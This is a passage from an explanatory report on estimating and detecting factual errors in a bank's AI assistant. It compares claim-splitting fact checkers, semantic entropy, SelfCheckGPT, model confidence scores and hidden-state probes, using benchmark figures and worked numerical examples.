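| BAFE | 89% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

FActScore did worst mainly because it consults only the subject's own Wikipedia page. For example, it rejected a true claim in an actor's biography about who directed one of his films, because that fact was on the film's page. Zhao's team suggests that SAFE's extra searches mostly returned duplicates and irrelevant text. All 786 claims came from biographies, which are unusually easy to split and look up.

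Song's team found other faults in SAFE. In a test on five texts, its relevance check removed 11% of 211 claims, but more than half of the removed claims were relevant. SAFE also splits sentences too finely. From one sentence about Longwood House, it extracted that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. An error in that sentence could therefore count several times.

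The team's replacement, VeriScore, extracts only checkable claims. Human raters preferred its claim lists to SAFE's in 93% of 360 comparisons. Researchers still use it with newer models, as *Only Say What You Know* (2026) does with GPT-5. VeriScore is slow, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) presents a faster successor.

### Splitting only the complicated sentences

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, question whether a checker should split every sentence. Their program lists the people, things and quantities in a sentence and links those connected by a stated fact. If the links form a single group with no long chains, the program checks the sentence as a whole. Otherwise, it checks each link separately, then runs a new search for any that remain undecided.

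The team tested this on three benchmarks, the largest of which has 5,020 sentences that people had fact-checked. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported sentences that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported sentences that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. With GPT-4o-mini as the checking model, balanced accuracy averaged 64.8% for ElementCheck, 64.5% for VeriScore and 53.5% for SAFE. These figures cover only the sentences on which each method reached a verdict. On the largest benchmark, ElementCheck needed 26 model calls and 21 searches per answer, compared with 45 and 34 for VeriScore and 125 and 94 for SAFE. ElementCheck's main advantage over VeriScore is therefore that it needs fewer calls and searches, though it was also better at telling contradicted sentences from undecided ones.

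One of the team's experiments helps explain the low scores. When GPT-4o-mini checked each sentence once against ten search results, it rejected only 16% of the unsupported sentences. With twenty results, it rejected 11%. With a second search aimed at the undecided part of the sentence, it rejected 52%. A bank that wants a better checker should therefore improve its search queries before adding more passages.

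### Entailment checks and databases built from documents

The bank's assistant answers from a limited set of documents, so its checker doesn't need the open web. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes HallDetect, a recent system for this case that measures groundedness rather than factuality.

A small language model copies out the claims in an answer. The program then cuts the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which gives 31 chunks of different lengths. An entailment classifier estimates how likely it is that each chunk implies the claim, and how likely it is that the chunk contradicts it. The claim's score is

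score = highest probability of entailment − highest probability of contradiction,

where the two values may come from different chunks. If the account terms contradict the claim about the first working day with probability 0.90, and no chunk implies it with more than 0.10, the score is −0.80. A single score of zero or less is enough to flag the whole answer.

If all the scores are positive, HallDetect subtracts their geometric mean from 1 and flags the answer if the result is above 0.5. An undecided claim can therefore also cause a flag. Suppose four claims score 0.9, and the claim about other banks scores 0.01 because no chunk mentions them. The geometric mean is 0.37, so the result is 0.63, and HallDetect flags the answer even though no document contradicts it.

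This strictness showed in tests on news summaries from the QAGS benchmark. HallDetect caught 96% to 100% of the unfaithful summaries, depending on which language model extracted the claims. The same classifier caught 52% when it compared each whole summary with the whole article. But only 58% to 64% of HallDetect's flags were correct, compared with 83% for the whole-summary comparison.

For a detector, F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors caught. HallDetect's F1 was 0.73 to 0.77 on QAGS, 0.68 to 0.73 on summaries with deliberately inserted errors, 0.46 to 0.67 on biomedical questions and 0.33 to 0.36 on summaries of dialogues. A detector that flagged everything would score 0.67 if half the answers were wrong. On the dialogue summaries, nearly four in five flags were false alarms. Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare HallDetect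 with the most similar specialised checkers. They also changed the splitting and the chunking together, so it is unclear which change raised the share of errors caught.

In *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (Vukovic, Lin and colleagues, September 2026), a language model extracts facts from the source documents and stores them in database tables. It then writes SQL queries to retrieve the entries relevant to each claim. Finally, it compares the results with its own initial assessment of the answer and gives a verdict.

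On RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers and summaries based on supplied documents, the SQL method reached an average F1 of 71.3 out of 100 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same model scored 65.7 when it checked atomic claims against the text and 61.6 when it judged answers directly. The improvement came from fewer false alarms, as 62% of the SQL method's flags were correct, compared with 53% for atomic claims. A model other researchers trained specially for the task scored higher, at 78.0. On 210 task-oriented dialogues from another benchmark, DiaHalu, the SQL method scored 58.1 and direct judging scored 53.5.

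The method depends on how well the model builds the tables. Vukovic and colleagues inspected 150 of the databases and found that 85% contained everything in the source. The method brought no improvement with GPT-OSS, a smaller open model. It also uses five successive prompts and about five times as much input text as direct judging.

### Errors in splitting

Current language models rarely invent claims when they split a text. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers inspected 410 extracted claims and found one that misrepresented the original and 13 others that made no sense without their context.

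Splitting a sentence into claims can lose the connection between them, even when each claim is faithful to the sentence. For example, a splitter may turn "Because you opened your account before 2020, you pay no monthly fee" into "You opened your account before 2020" and "You pay no monthly fee". Both claims may be true even if the real reason is that the customer is a student, who will start paying after graduation. Song's team also argues that verifying the parts of a complex claim does not verify the connection between them.

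Splitting an answer too little can let unsupported claims pass. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports a recurring error of treating a statement with several parts as one claim and accepting it when the evidence supported only some of those parts.

Studies disagree about whether splitting improves the final verdict. The survey *SoK* (2026) attributes the mixed results to the noise that splitting adds, which competes with the gains in accuracy. A plausible explanation from *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) is that splitting helps only when the checker has evidence matched to each smaller claim and judges those claims reliably. The first condition favours the bank, whose price list has a separate entry for each fee.

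### When the search finds nothing

A claim can be true even if a checker finds no evidence for it. Song's team had people compare 320 claims with Google results. They judged 55% of the claims supported, 2.8% contradicted and 42% undecided. VeriScore counts the last two groups together as unsupported. If the bank read that total as an error rate, it would report 45%. Even if every verdict was right, the true share of false claims could be anywhere from 2.8% to 45%.

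Further searching may not settle the undecided claims. The researchers took 15 of them and read the full web pages behind the search results. Two claims were too vague to check, and the full pages confirmed one. New searches on the other 12 found weak evidence against one and left 11 undecided. The bank should therefore report undecided claims as a separate figure. If that figure rises for one topic, the bank's documents on that topic probably have a gap.

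Models seem to read evidence better than they find it. In *FineVerify* (2026), human reviewers agreed with about 96% of the verdicts ("supported", "not found" or "contradicted") given by GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-flash. That test measured only whether the verdicts matched the retrieved text. Weaker checkers also misread the text itself. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) reports that a small model's typical errors include accepting a claim because its wording resembles the source and rejecting one because a single detail lacks evidence.

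Wrong sources are harder to detect than missing ones, because they produce a confident verdict. If the checker reuses the passages that the assistant received, it will approve an answer based on the wrong passage. A fresh search of the bank's documents can catch that mistake, but it won't help if the whole collection is out of date, as with the old £85,000 deposit limit.

### True claims that mislead

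An answer can mislead even if every claim in it is true. For example, "You missed a payment. The bank lowered your overdraft limit" suggests that the missed payment led to the lower limit. If the bank lowered the limit first, that explanation is wrong, but a checker that looks at one claim at a time finds no error. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) tests this kind of reordering. It proposes a score that also accounts for the order of events and reports that the score outperforms existing claim-based methods by over 8%.

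Leaving out a condition has a similar effect. Suppose the assistant writes that a savings account pays 4% and allows withdrawals at any time. Both claims are true, but the account pays 4% only in months without a withdrawal. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) found this pattern in summaries of discussions between AI agents, where missing caveats and conditions could make the remaining facts misleading.

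F1@K penalises short answers but cannot identify which fact is missing. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) proposes a more useful check, in which a program writes questions from the source documents, answers them once from the documents and once from the model's output, and compares the two sets of answers. For the savings account, a question such as "When does the 4% rate apply?" would reveal the omission. *Beyond Precision* (2026) adds weights, so that omitting an important condition lowers the score more than omitting a minor detail.

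Instructing a model to be thorough does not reliably make it include more of the relevant facts. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) tested five models on explaining events from motor-racing data, using a complete list of the facts. When told to state every supportable fact, the models included 47% of the relevant facts on average, down from 60%, and only two models improved.

### Facts that the bank owns

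The bank sets its own fees, interest rates and terms, so it can check many claims against its records instead of searching text. Breeden recommends that the checking model look for one specific item at a time and compare each with the institution's database. The checker would extract the product, account type, item (monthly fee) and value (£10) from the overdraft answer, then look up the entry in force that day. Comparing two numbers is exact, unlike comparing embeddings, but the checker can still extract a detail wrongly and, for instance, look up the fee for a business account.

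A complete record also settles many undecided claims. If the price list contains every fee the bank charges, and the assistant mentions a £3 fee for paper statements that isn't on the list, the claim is false. The bank can draw this conclusion only where its records are complete.

Some answers include arithmetic, such as the cost of an overdraft over a year. *SoK* describes a system called VeriFin, which takes figures from companies' official filings and passes each claim to a solver, a program that checks logical and numerical statements exactly. VeriFin accepted none of 600 false claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92. A checker that rejected everything would get the same result, so the bank would also need to count the true claims a checker rejects.

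For compliance with regulations, Breeden proposes that people write a list of assertions that must hold for every acceptable message, and the screening model then checks each message against it. The bank could use the same method for factual accuracy, with assertions such as these:

- Any deposit protection limit in the answer is £120,000.
- Any overdraft fee appears with the type of account it applies to.
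- Any mention of the 4% savings rate includes the condition on withdrawals.
- The answer does not promise that an application will succeed.

The assertions about overdraft fees and the savings rate would catch omissions that a check of individual claims misses. But the list covers only problems its writers foresaw, and someone must update it when terms change. Breeden gives no figures on how many errors such a list catches, and the language model that applies it may be biased.

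## Asking the same model many times and measuring disagreement

The bank couldn't tell from its documents whether most other banks charge more for overdrafts. For claims like this, it can ask the assistant the same question several more times and compare the answers. If the assistant's language model has learned a fact well, its random choices almost always change only the wording, so the answers agree. If it hasn't, several answers may be about equally likely, and the model may give a different one each time. Disagreement is therefore a sign that the model made up its answer, and the bank can measure it without a reference answer or a source.

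### SelfCheckGPT

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) introduced an early detector of this kind. It uses only the text a model returns, so it works even if the vendor keeps the model's internal probabilities secret.

The program splits the answer under test into sentences. It then asks the model the same question N more times and compares each sentence with each of the new answers, or samples. In one version, an entailment classifier estimates the probability that a sample contradicts the sentence, and the sentence's score is the average:

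score = (1/N) × Σₙ P(sample n contradicts the sentence).

Suppose the assistant tells a customer that another bank holds incoming transfers for two working days, and the classifier gives five samples contradiction probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. The score is their average, 0.70, so the sentence is suspect. In another version, a language model is asked whether each sample supports the sentence, and the score rises with the share of "no" answers. This version gives a higher score to a sentence whose subject the samples never mention, because a sample that doesn't support the sentence counts as a "no" even if it doesn't contradict it.

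For the original test, GPT-3 wrote 238 passages about people, and human annotators labelled their 1,908 sentences. The team compared each passage with 20 samples and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flags that are correct as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The entailment version scored 92.5 out of 100 and the yes-or-no version 93.4. Random flags would have scored 73.0, because 73% of the sentences contained an error. At the bank, where 4% of answers are wrong, random flags would score about 4. The test therefore shows that the method ranks sentences well, but it can't be used to predict what share of the bank's flags would be correct.

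### Semantic entropy

Another way to measure disagreement is to see how widely the samples spread over different meanings. A standard measure of spread is entropy, which is zero when only one outcome is possible and rises as more outcomes become about equally likely. But entropy computed directly on text also counts differences in wording. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates the problem with a question about the capital of France. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy over wordings is 0.94, the same as if the second answer had been "Rome". When the two correct wordings count as one answer with probability 0.9, the entropy falls to 0.33.

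Semantic entropy is this second figure. The program samples several answers, puts answers with the same meaning into one group, and computes

H = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over the groups and p is each group's share of the probability.

Suppose a customer asks how much notice she must give before withdrawing from a savings account. Of ten samples, six give 30 days, three give 60 days and one gives 90 days, each in its own words. Then

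H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms. If all ten samples gave the same notice period, H would be 0. If they gave ten different periods, it would be ln 10, or 2.30.

The score applies to the question, so it is 0.90 whichever of the three answers the customer received. SelfCheckGPT scores each answer instead. With a perfect contradiction classifier, "30 days" would score 0.4, because four of the ten samples contradict it, and "90 days" would score 0.9. SelfCheckGPT's score is more useful if the bank wants to find the customers who received an unusual answer.

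The example counts samples, which is the only option when the vendor hides the model's probabilities. When they are available, the program can weight each sample by its probability, the product of the probabilities of its successive pieces of text. This product is tiny for long answers, so the program usually averages the logarithms of those probabilities over the length of the answer. It then rescales the groups' totals to add up to 1. In tests, counting has performed about as well as weighting.

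### Deciding which answers mean the same

Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. "Ten pounds" and "The monthly fee is £10" pass this test if the customer asked about the monthly fee. Kuhn's team used DeBERTa, a small entailment classifier, and checked it against 300 answers they had labelled by hand. It was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a supplied paragraph. A single mistake that splits one of ten equivalent answers into its own group raises the entropy from 0 to 0.33.

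Even a perfect classifier can give an unhelpful result when answers differ in detail. "£10 a month, on the last working day" entails "£10 a month", but not the reverse, so two-way entailment puts them in separate groups. Similarly, when a model answered a question about the launch of a television service, some samples gave the full date and others only the year, so the method wrongly flagged the answer as invented.

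A looser rule groups two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule joins the two answers about the fee, but it can also put contradictory answers in the same group, because the program saves time by comparing each new answer with only one member of each group. If that member is "£10 a month", the group can include both "£10 on the first working day" and "£10 on the last working day".

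Some questions have several correct answers that don't entail each other. A customer who asks how to close an account might hear that she can do it in the app, in a branch or by phone. If the samples are split among these options, the entropy is high even though every answer is true. High entropy can also mean that the question is ambiguous, as when a customer asks about a daily withdrawal limit that depends on the type of account. The bank should therefore look at the question before concluding from a high score that the answer is wrong.

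### How well semantic entropy predicts errors

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues published the largest early test, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, in *Nature* in 2024. They aimed to detect only what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For instance, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might name the correct protein variant in one sample and a different variant in the next.

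The team tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 400 questions from each of five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and elementary maths. For each question, a model gave one main answer at a low temperature and ten samples at a higher temperature, a setting that makes its choice of text more random. GPT-4 judged whether the main answer was right by comparing it with a reference answer.

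Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy without grouping by meaning scored 0.69, asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70, and a classifier trained on the model's internal state scored 0.69. An AUROC of 0.79 means that if one right answer and one wrong answer are picked at random, the right one will have the higher semantic entropy about one time in five. Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. These scores understate how well the method detects confabulations, because the test counted every kind of error, not only confabulations.

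In this test, Farquhar and colleagues had the models answer from memory because models that received the supporting passages made too few errors to study. The bank's assistant always receives passages, so the earlier test by Kuhn and colleagues is closer to its situation. With the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia answered from memory but 0.77 on questions about a supplied paragraph. On the trivia questions, ten samples contained an average of 1.9 different meanings when the model was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. With a paragraph to read, the averages were 1.3 and 1.8, so there was much less disagreement to detect.

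Calculations are even harder to check. *SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on GPT-4o's solutions to 998 competition mathematics problems. Only 137 of the solutions were fully correct. The detectors caught wrong solutions but were poor at confirming right ones. Comparing solutions as text is unreliable because two solutions can share most of their steps and reach different results, or take different routes to the same result. If the assistant calculates a year's overdraft interest, the bank should have the program compare only the final figures.

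### Longer answers

An answer with many claims needs a different procedure, because no two samples will make the same claims in the same order. Farquhar and colleagues found that regenerating a biography sentence by sentence didn't help, since one sample might describe the person's family and another the person's job. Those samples differ in the order of their topics, which tells us little about whether the facts are right.

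They instead split the biography into claims. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer. The original model answered each question three times, in as few words as possible. The program computed the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, then averaged the results over the six questions. If more than half of the answers to a question were refusals, such as "unknown", the program assigned that question the highest possible entropy.

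The team tried this on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. The method ranked the claims better than either of two alternatives that asked GPT-4 whether each claim was true. The test was small, and the team traced most of the method's mistakes to poorly aimed questions.

### Errors that the model repeats

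Ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of 0, the same as ten identical right ones. For example, if the model relies on the old information sheet for every sample, all ten answers are likely to give the outdated deposit limit, and that answer will then get the best possible semantic entropy score. Farquhar's team acknowledges that the method does not address errors that come from false training data or systematic faults in reasoning.

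Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such errors are. They recorded the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely next piece of text, then drew 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a self-consistent error if the first answer was wrong and all 15 samples had the same meaning. This definition is slightly loose, because a model that gives a different answer 5% of the time still has a 46% chance (0.95¹⁵) of producing 15 matching samples.

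One study counted errors on science and trivia questions for nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, stayed about the same or rose slightly. The errors that remain in a larger model are therefore harder to find by repeated sampling. All nine models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

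A model upgrade could mislead a bank if it reduces inconsistent errors more than self-consistent ones. Suppose the bank's assistant makes 300 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors a week, and a larger model cuts the inconsistent errors to 100 but leaves the others unchanged. Total errors fall by half, but the errors that cause disagreement fall by two-thirds. A manager who follows only the disagreement score will overestimate the improvement.

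Tan's team also compared four families of detector on the two kinds of error. The table gives the AUROC averaged over both question sets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The team trained the classifiers in the last two rows on one question set and tested them on the other.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's text | 0.56 | 0.75 |
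| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Classifier on the model's hidden states | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| The same classifier plus a second model's hidden states | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Among methods that needed no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors, but it did no better than guessing on self-consistent ones. Its average score on self-consistent errors is slightly below 0.5 because some right answers come with varied samples, which makes them look more suspect than a wrong answer that never varies. This failure follows almost directly from how the team selected the errors. The other detectors also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative because they don't compare samples. Self-consistent errors resemble correct answers in the model's probabilities and, to a lesser extent, in its hidden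 states, the internal numbers it uses to compute the next piece of text.

A second model helps because different models seldom repeat the same mistake. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the question and the first model's answer, trained a classifier on the second model's hidden states, and combined the two classifiers' scores:

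score = (1 − λ) × first model's score + λ × second model's score,

where they chose the λ between 0 and 1 that worked best on validation data.

Most of the benefit can come from the second model alone. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.825 using Qwen's hidden states, 0.874 using Llama3.1-70B's, and 0.879 using both. The bank's vendor is unlikely to reveal the assistant's hidden states, but the bank could run an open model on its own computers and use only that model's score. It would still need labelled answers to train the classifier, and the score wouldn't account for the change in the deposit limit unless the second model's training data or documents included it.

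### Errors that build on earlier errors

A model generates each part of an answer from everything it has written so far, including its mistakes. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that she has a premium account, it may go on to say that she has free travel insurance and a larger overdraft. These claims are also false, but they would be true if she had a premium account.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this effect in long answers by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A Claude model with web search labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. In the largest model, 29% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with 50% of those that followed an unsupported claim. The ratio between these rates was 1.71, compared with 1.08 in the smallest model. To reduce the influence of difficult topics, these figures include only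 answers that contained both kinds of claim. Some of that influence probably remains, because an answer on an obscure subject can contain one supported claim and many unsupported ones.

The difference of 21 percentage points corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 between neighbouring claims, higher than the 0.1 that Zhao and colleagues found for GPT-4o. Both results suggest that an error in one claim makes an error in the next somewhat more likely, though most claims in a long answer are still right or wrong for other reasons.

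The paper's title refers to how errors accumulate within an answer. On one set of prompts, the estimated error rate of the 32-billion-parameter model rose from 11% at the start of an answer to about 28% at the end, while the smallest model's rose from 63% to about 72%. The larger model's error rate increased much more in relative terms but remained far lower throughout.

Chakrabarti then tested whether repeated sampling detects the later errors. For each unsupported claim, an entailment classifier labeled each of 25 new answers to the same prompt as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The score was the entropy over these three groups. Later errors in a run of consecutive unsupported claims scored 28% to 34% lower than the errors that began the runs, depending on the model, which made them harder to detect. They were also nearly four times as common (10,900 against 2,858).

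This scoring rule may exaggerate the problem. If hardly any of the 25 fresh answers mentions travel insurance, nearly all of them fall into the "neither" group, and the entropy is close to 0, as it would be if nearly all had confirmed the claim. The yes-or-no version of SelfCheckGPT would treat the omission as a lack of support and flag the claim. Chakrabarti doesn't present the experiment as a comparison of detectors, and no person checked the labels.

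The procedure for biographies has a different weakness here, because when it asks the model a question about a claim, it includes the text that came before the claim. If that text already states that the customer has a premium account, the new answers will probably mention free travel insurance too, and their agreement will make the false claim look reliable. Sampling new answers to the customer's original question avoids this problem, but many of those answers won't address the claim. The bank could use both methods and give extra attention to claims that appear in only one sample.

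### Temperature, number of samples and cost

The amount of disagreement depends partly on the sampling temperature. At a temperature near 0, a model gives almost the same answer every time, so even a guess looks consistent. At a high temperature, the samples vary more but are less accurate. Kuhn's team got the best AUROC on trivia at 0.5. Farquhar's team used a temperature of 1 and reported that the details of sampling made little difference. The bank can try a few temperatures on questions that its staff have checked.

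Once the bank has chosen its settings, it should keep them fixed, or the score may change when the assistant's accuracy hasn't. It should also keep the number of samples fixed, because the highest possible entropy is ln 5 (1.61) with five samples and ln 10 (2.30) with ten, so a threshold chosen for five samples doesn't suit ten. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples were often enough.

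Generating the samples usually takes the most compute. Grouping ten answers takes at most 45 comparisons, or nine if they all mean the same thing, and a small classifier can make each comparison quickly. The method needs more compute when a large language model also writes questions or compares texts. The table shows three of the methods applied to the bank's 10,000 weekly answers, assuming five sentences and ten claims per answer.

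| Method | Extra language-model calls per answer | Extra calls per week |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy with ten samples and a small classifier | 10 | 100,000 |
| SelfCheckGPT with 20 samples and yes-or-no questions | 120 | 1,200,000 |
| Semantic entropy for each claim, as in the biography test | 201 | 2,010,000 |

The bank can reduce the cost by testing only some answers. To track average disagreement, it could test 500 randomly chosen answers each week, which would take 5,000 extra calls with the cheapest method. To catch individual errors, it would do better to test every answer on topics where a mistake is harmful, such as deposit protection, and skip answers about opening hours, which a program can check against a list.

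## Reading the model's own confidence

The bank can avoid repeated sampling by estimating how confident the model was in the one answer the customer received. It can use any of four common signals, each of which requires different access to the model.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probabilities behind the text, which some vendors withhold | None |
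| Probability that the answer is true | The probability of a single word | One short call |
| Confidence stated in words | Only the text | None, or one short call |
| Probe on hidden states | The model's internal numbers, so usually an open model that the bank runs itself | Almost none once the probe is trained |

### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Suppose the assistant writes "The monthly fee is £10" as five tokens with probabilities of 0.80, 0.70, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.60. The probability of the whole sentence is their product, 0.33. This is low partly because the model could have begun with other words, such as "An overdraft costs", which has nothing to do with the fee. A detector can reduce this effect by using the geometric mean of the probabilities, which adjusts for the answer's length and is 0.80 here, or by using the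 lowest probability, which here is the 0.60 for "£10".

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, tested how well each signal separated the mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, could solve from those it couldn't. They scored each signal by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two groups. The lowest token probability in one answer did well, scoring 0.76, compared with 0.78 for agreement among five answers and 0.75 for semantic entropy over five answers.

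Token probabilities are less useful on factual questions. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (Yao, Feng and Xia, 2026) tested four open models on four sets of factual questions. For three models, the length-averaged probability had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.62, and for the fourth it ranged from 0.59 to 0.76. A method that compared ten samples by meaning scored 0.66 to 0.81.

A further problem for the bank's assistant is that each probability depends on all the text in the model's input, including the retrieved passages. If the assistant copies the £85,000 deposit limit from the old information sheet, the model will probably assign the figure a probability close to 1.

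### Asking the model about its answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided the problem of wording by having the model judge its own answers. They show the model a question and its answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read the probability the model assigns to "true", which they call P(True). This method worked better in larger models, and better still when the model saw several of its other sampled answers before judging one.

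The team also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. These predictions carried over only partly to new kinds of question, where they were less well calibrated.

In tests by Yao and colleagues, a version of the true-or-false question had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.81. It outperformed averaged token probability in most of the 16 combinations of model and question set, and it required no training. But the same model writes and judges the answer, so a false belief can affect both steps.

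When a vendor returns only text, the bank can ask the assistant to state its confidence as a percentage. Evidence on how well this works comes mostly from older models. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that the stated confidence of chat models such as GPT-4 was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that stated confidence was still too high, mostly between 80% and 100% and in multiples of five. If the assistant attaches "95%" to nearly every answer, the bank can't use the figure to choose which answers to review.

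Training can improve such self-assessment. Yang and colleagues had models decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. Without training, Qwen3-4B's decisions on mathematics problems heavily favored one option and had a macro F1 of 0.51. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions raised this to 0.80 without reducing the model's ability to solve the problems. Simply fine-tuning the model to output the right decision left it with 13% of its original problem-solving performance. Both kinds of training used problems with known answers.

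### From confidence to an error rate

If a model's confidence scores are calibrated, an answer with confidence c has a 1 − c chance of being wrong, so for n answers,

estimated error rate = (1/n) × Σ (1 − cᵢ).

Suppose the week's 10,000 answers fall into three groups.

| Answers | Confidence | Expected errors | Actual accuracy if overconfident | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 99% | 70 | 97% | 210 |
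| 2,000 | 95% | 100 | 90% | 200 |
| 1,000 | 77% | 230 | 60% | 400 |
| **10,000** | | **400** | | **810** |

If the scores are calibrated, the 4% estimate is right on average. If the model is overconfident as in the table, the bank will still report 4% when the true error rate is 8.1%. The gap is the average confidence minus the actual accuracy (96% − 91.9%), and using more answers won't reduce it. The scores are still good for choosing which answers to review, because the groups with lower confidence are also less accurate.

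As with a detector's flags, mistakes in individual scores can cancel out in the total. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, a fine-tuned model chose to solve 82.4% of the problems itself and could in fact solve 81.8%, but only 79% of its individual decisions were correct.

Confidence scores alone do not show whether they are calibrated. Suppose the assistant said with 99% confidence that the deposit limit was £85,000, once on the day before the limit rose and again on the day it rose. The second answer would be wrong, but only someone who checked the limit could tell, because the question, answer and confidence would be the same on both days.

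The bank can correct overconfident scores if it has some answers labelled as right or wrong. Kadavath's team found that a model trained on human preferences gave overconfident probabilities on multiple-choice questions, and that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the overconfidence. The equivalent correction for a true-or-false score is to divide the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 2.5. For example, a probability of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.6. Dividing by 2.5 gives 1.84, which corresponds to a probability of 0.86. The right divisor varies between models and tasks, and the bank needs the labelled answers to choose it.

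Checking high confidence scores takes many labels because errors are rare among high-confidence answers. If experts check 100 answers from the group given 99% confidence, and that group's true accuracy is 97%, they have about a one-in-five chance of finding no more than one error and concluding that the scores are fine. Calibration may also fail when customers start asking different questions, which makes it harder to estimate accuracy from confidence after such a shift.

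### Training a probe on hidden states

Researchers call a small classifier trained on hidden states, like the one Tan's team used, a probe. It takes one hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers that a layer of the model computes for a token, and estimates whether the statement is false. The simplest kind computes

P(false) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each number in it, and b is a constant. To train the probe, researchers collect statements labelled true or false, record the hidden state at the last token of each, and adjust w and b until the estimates match the labels as closely as possible. In use, the model computes the hidden states anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost.

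In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network as an early probe of this kind. They used statements on six subjects, including cities, chemical elements and companies, and trained the probe on all but one subject. On the remaining subject, it classified 71% to 83% of statements correctly, depending on the language model. The result does not justify the paper's title, because the probe might have learned something that merely tends to accompany truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) reported in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that such probes failed to generalize to negated statements. A probe trained on "The account has a monthly fee" might therefore misjudge "The account has no monthly fee".

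Correctness labels are expensive, so Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes without them in *Semantic Entropy Probes*. They sampled several answers to each training question, computed the semantic entropy, and trained a linear probe to predict from one hidden state whether that entropy was high or low. The method therefore needs repeated sampling only during training. These probes detected errors on unfamiliar question sets better than probes trained directly on correctness. Like semantic entropy itself, however, they are weak at detecting wrong answers that the model gives consistently.

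Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used a language model with web search to label the names, dates and citations in long answers as supported or unsupported. They then trained probes on these labels to score every token, which lets a program flag an invented name while the model is still writing. For Llama-3.3-70B, the probes had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. Although the labels covered only entities, the probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems. The bank would still need to test them on statements such as "You can withdraw at any time", where the error may be a missing condition.

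### Probes on unfamiliar subjects

Yao and colleagues tested how well a probe of Azaria and Mitchell's type transfers to a new subject. They trained it on general questions and tested it on biomedical ones, then compared it with a probe trained on biomedical questions. They also designed a new probe that removes part of the information about the question. If a is the hidden state at the end of the answer and q the one at the end of the question, the new probe uses

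v = a − ((a·q)/(q·q)) × q,

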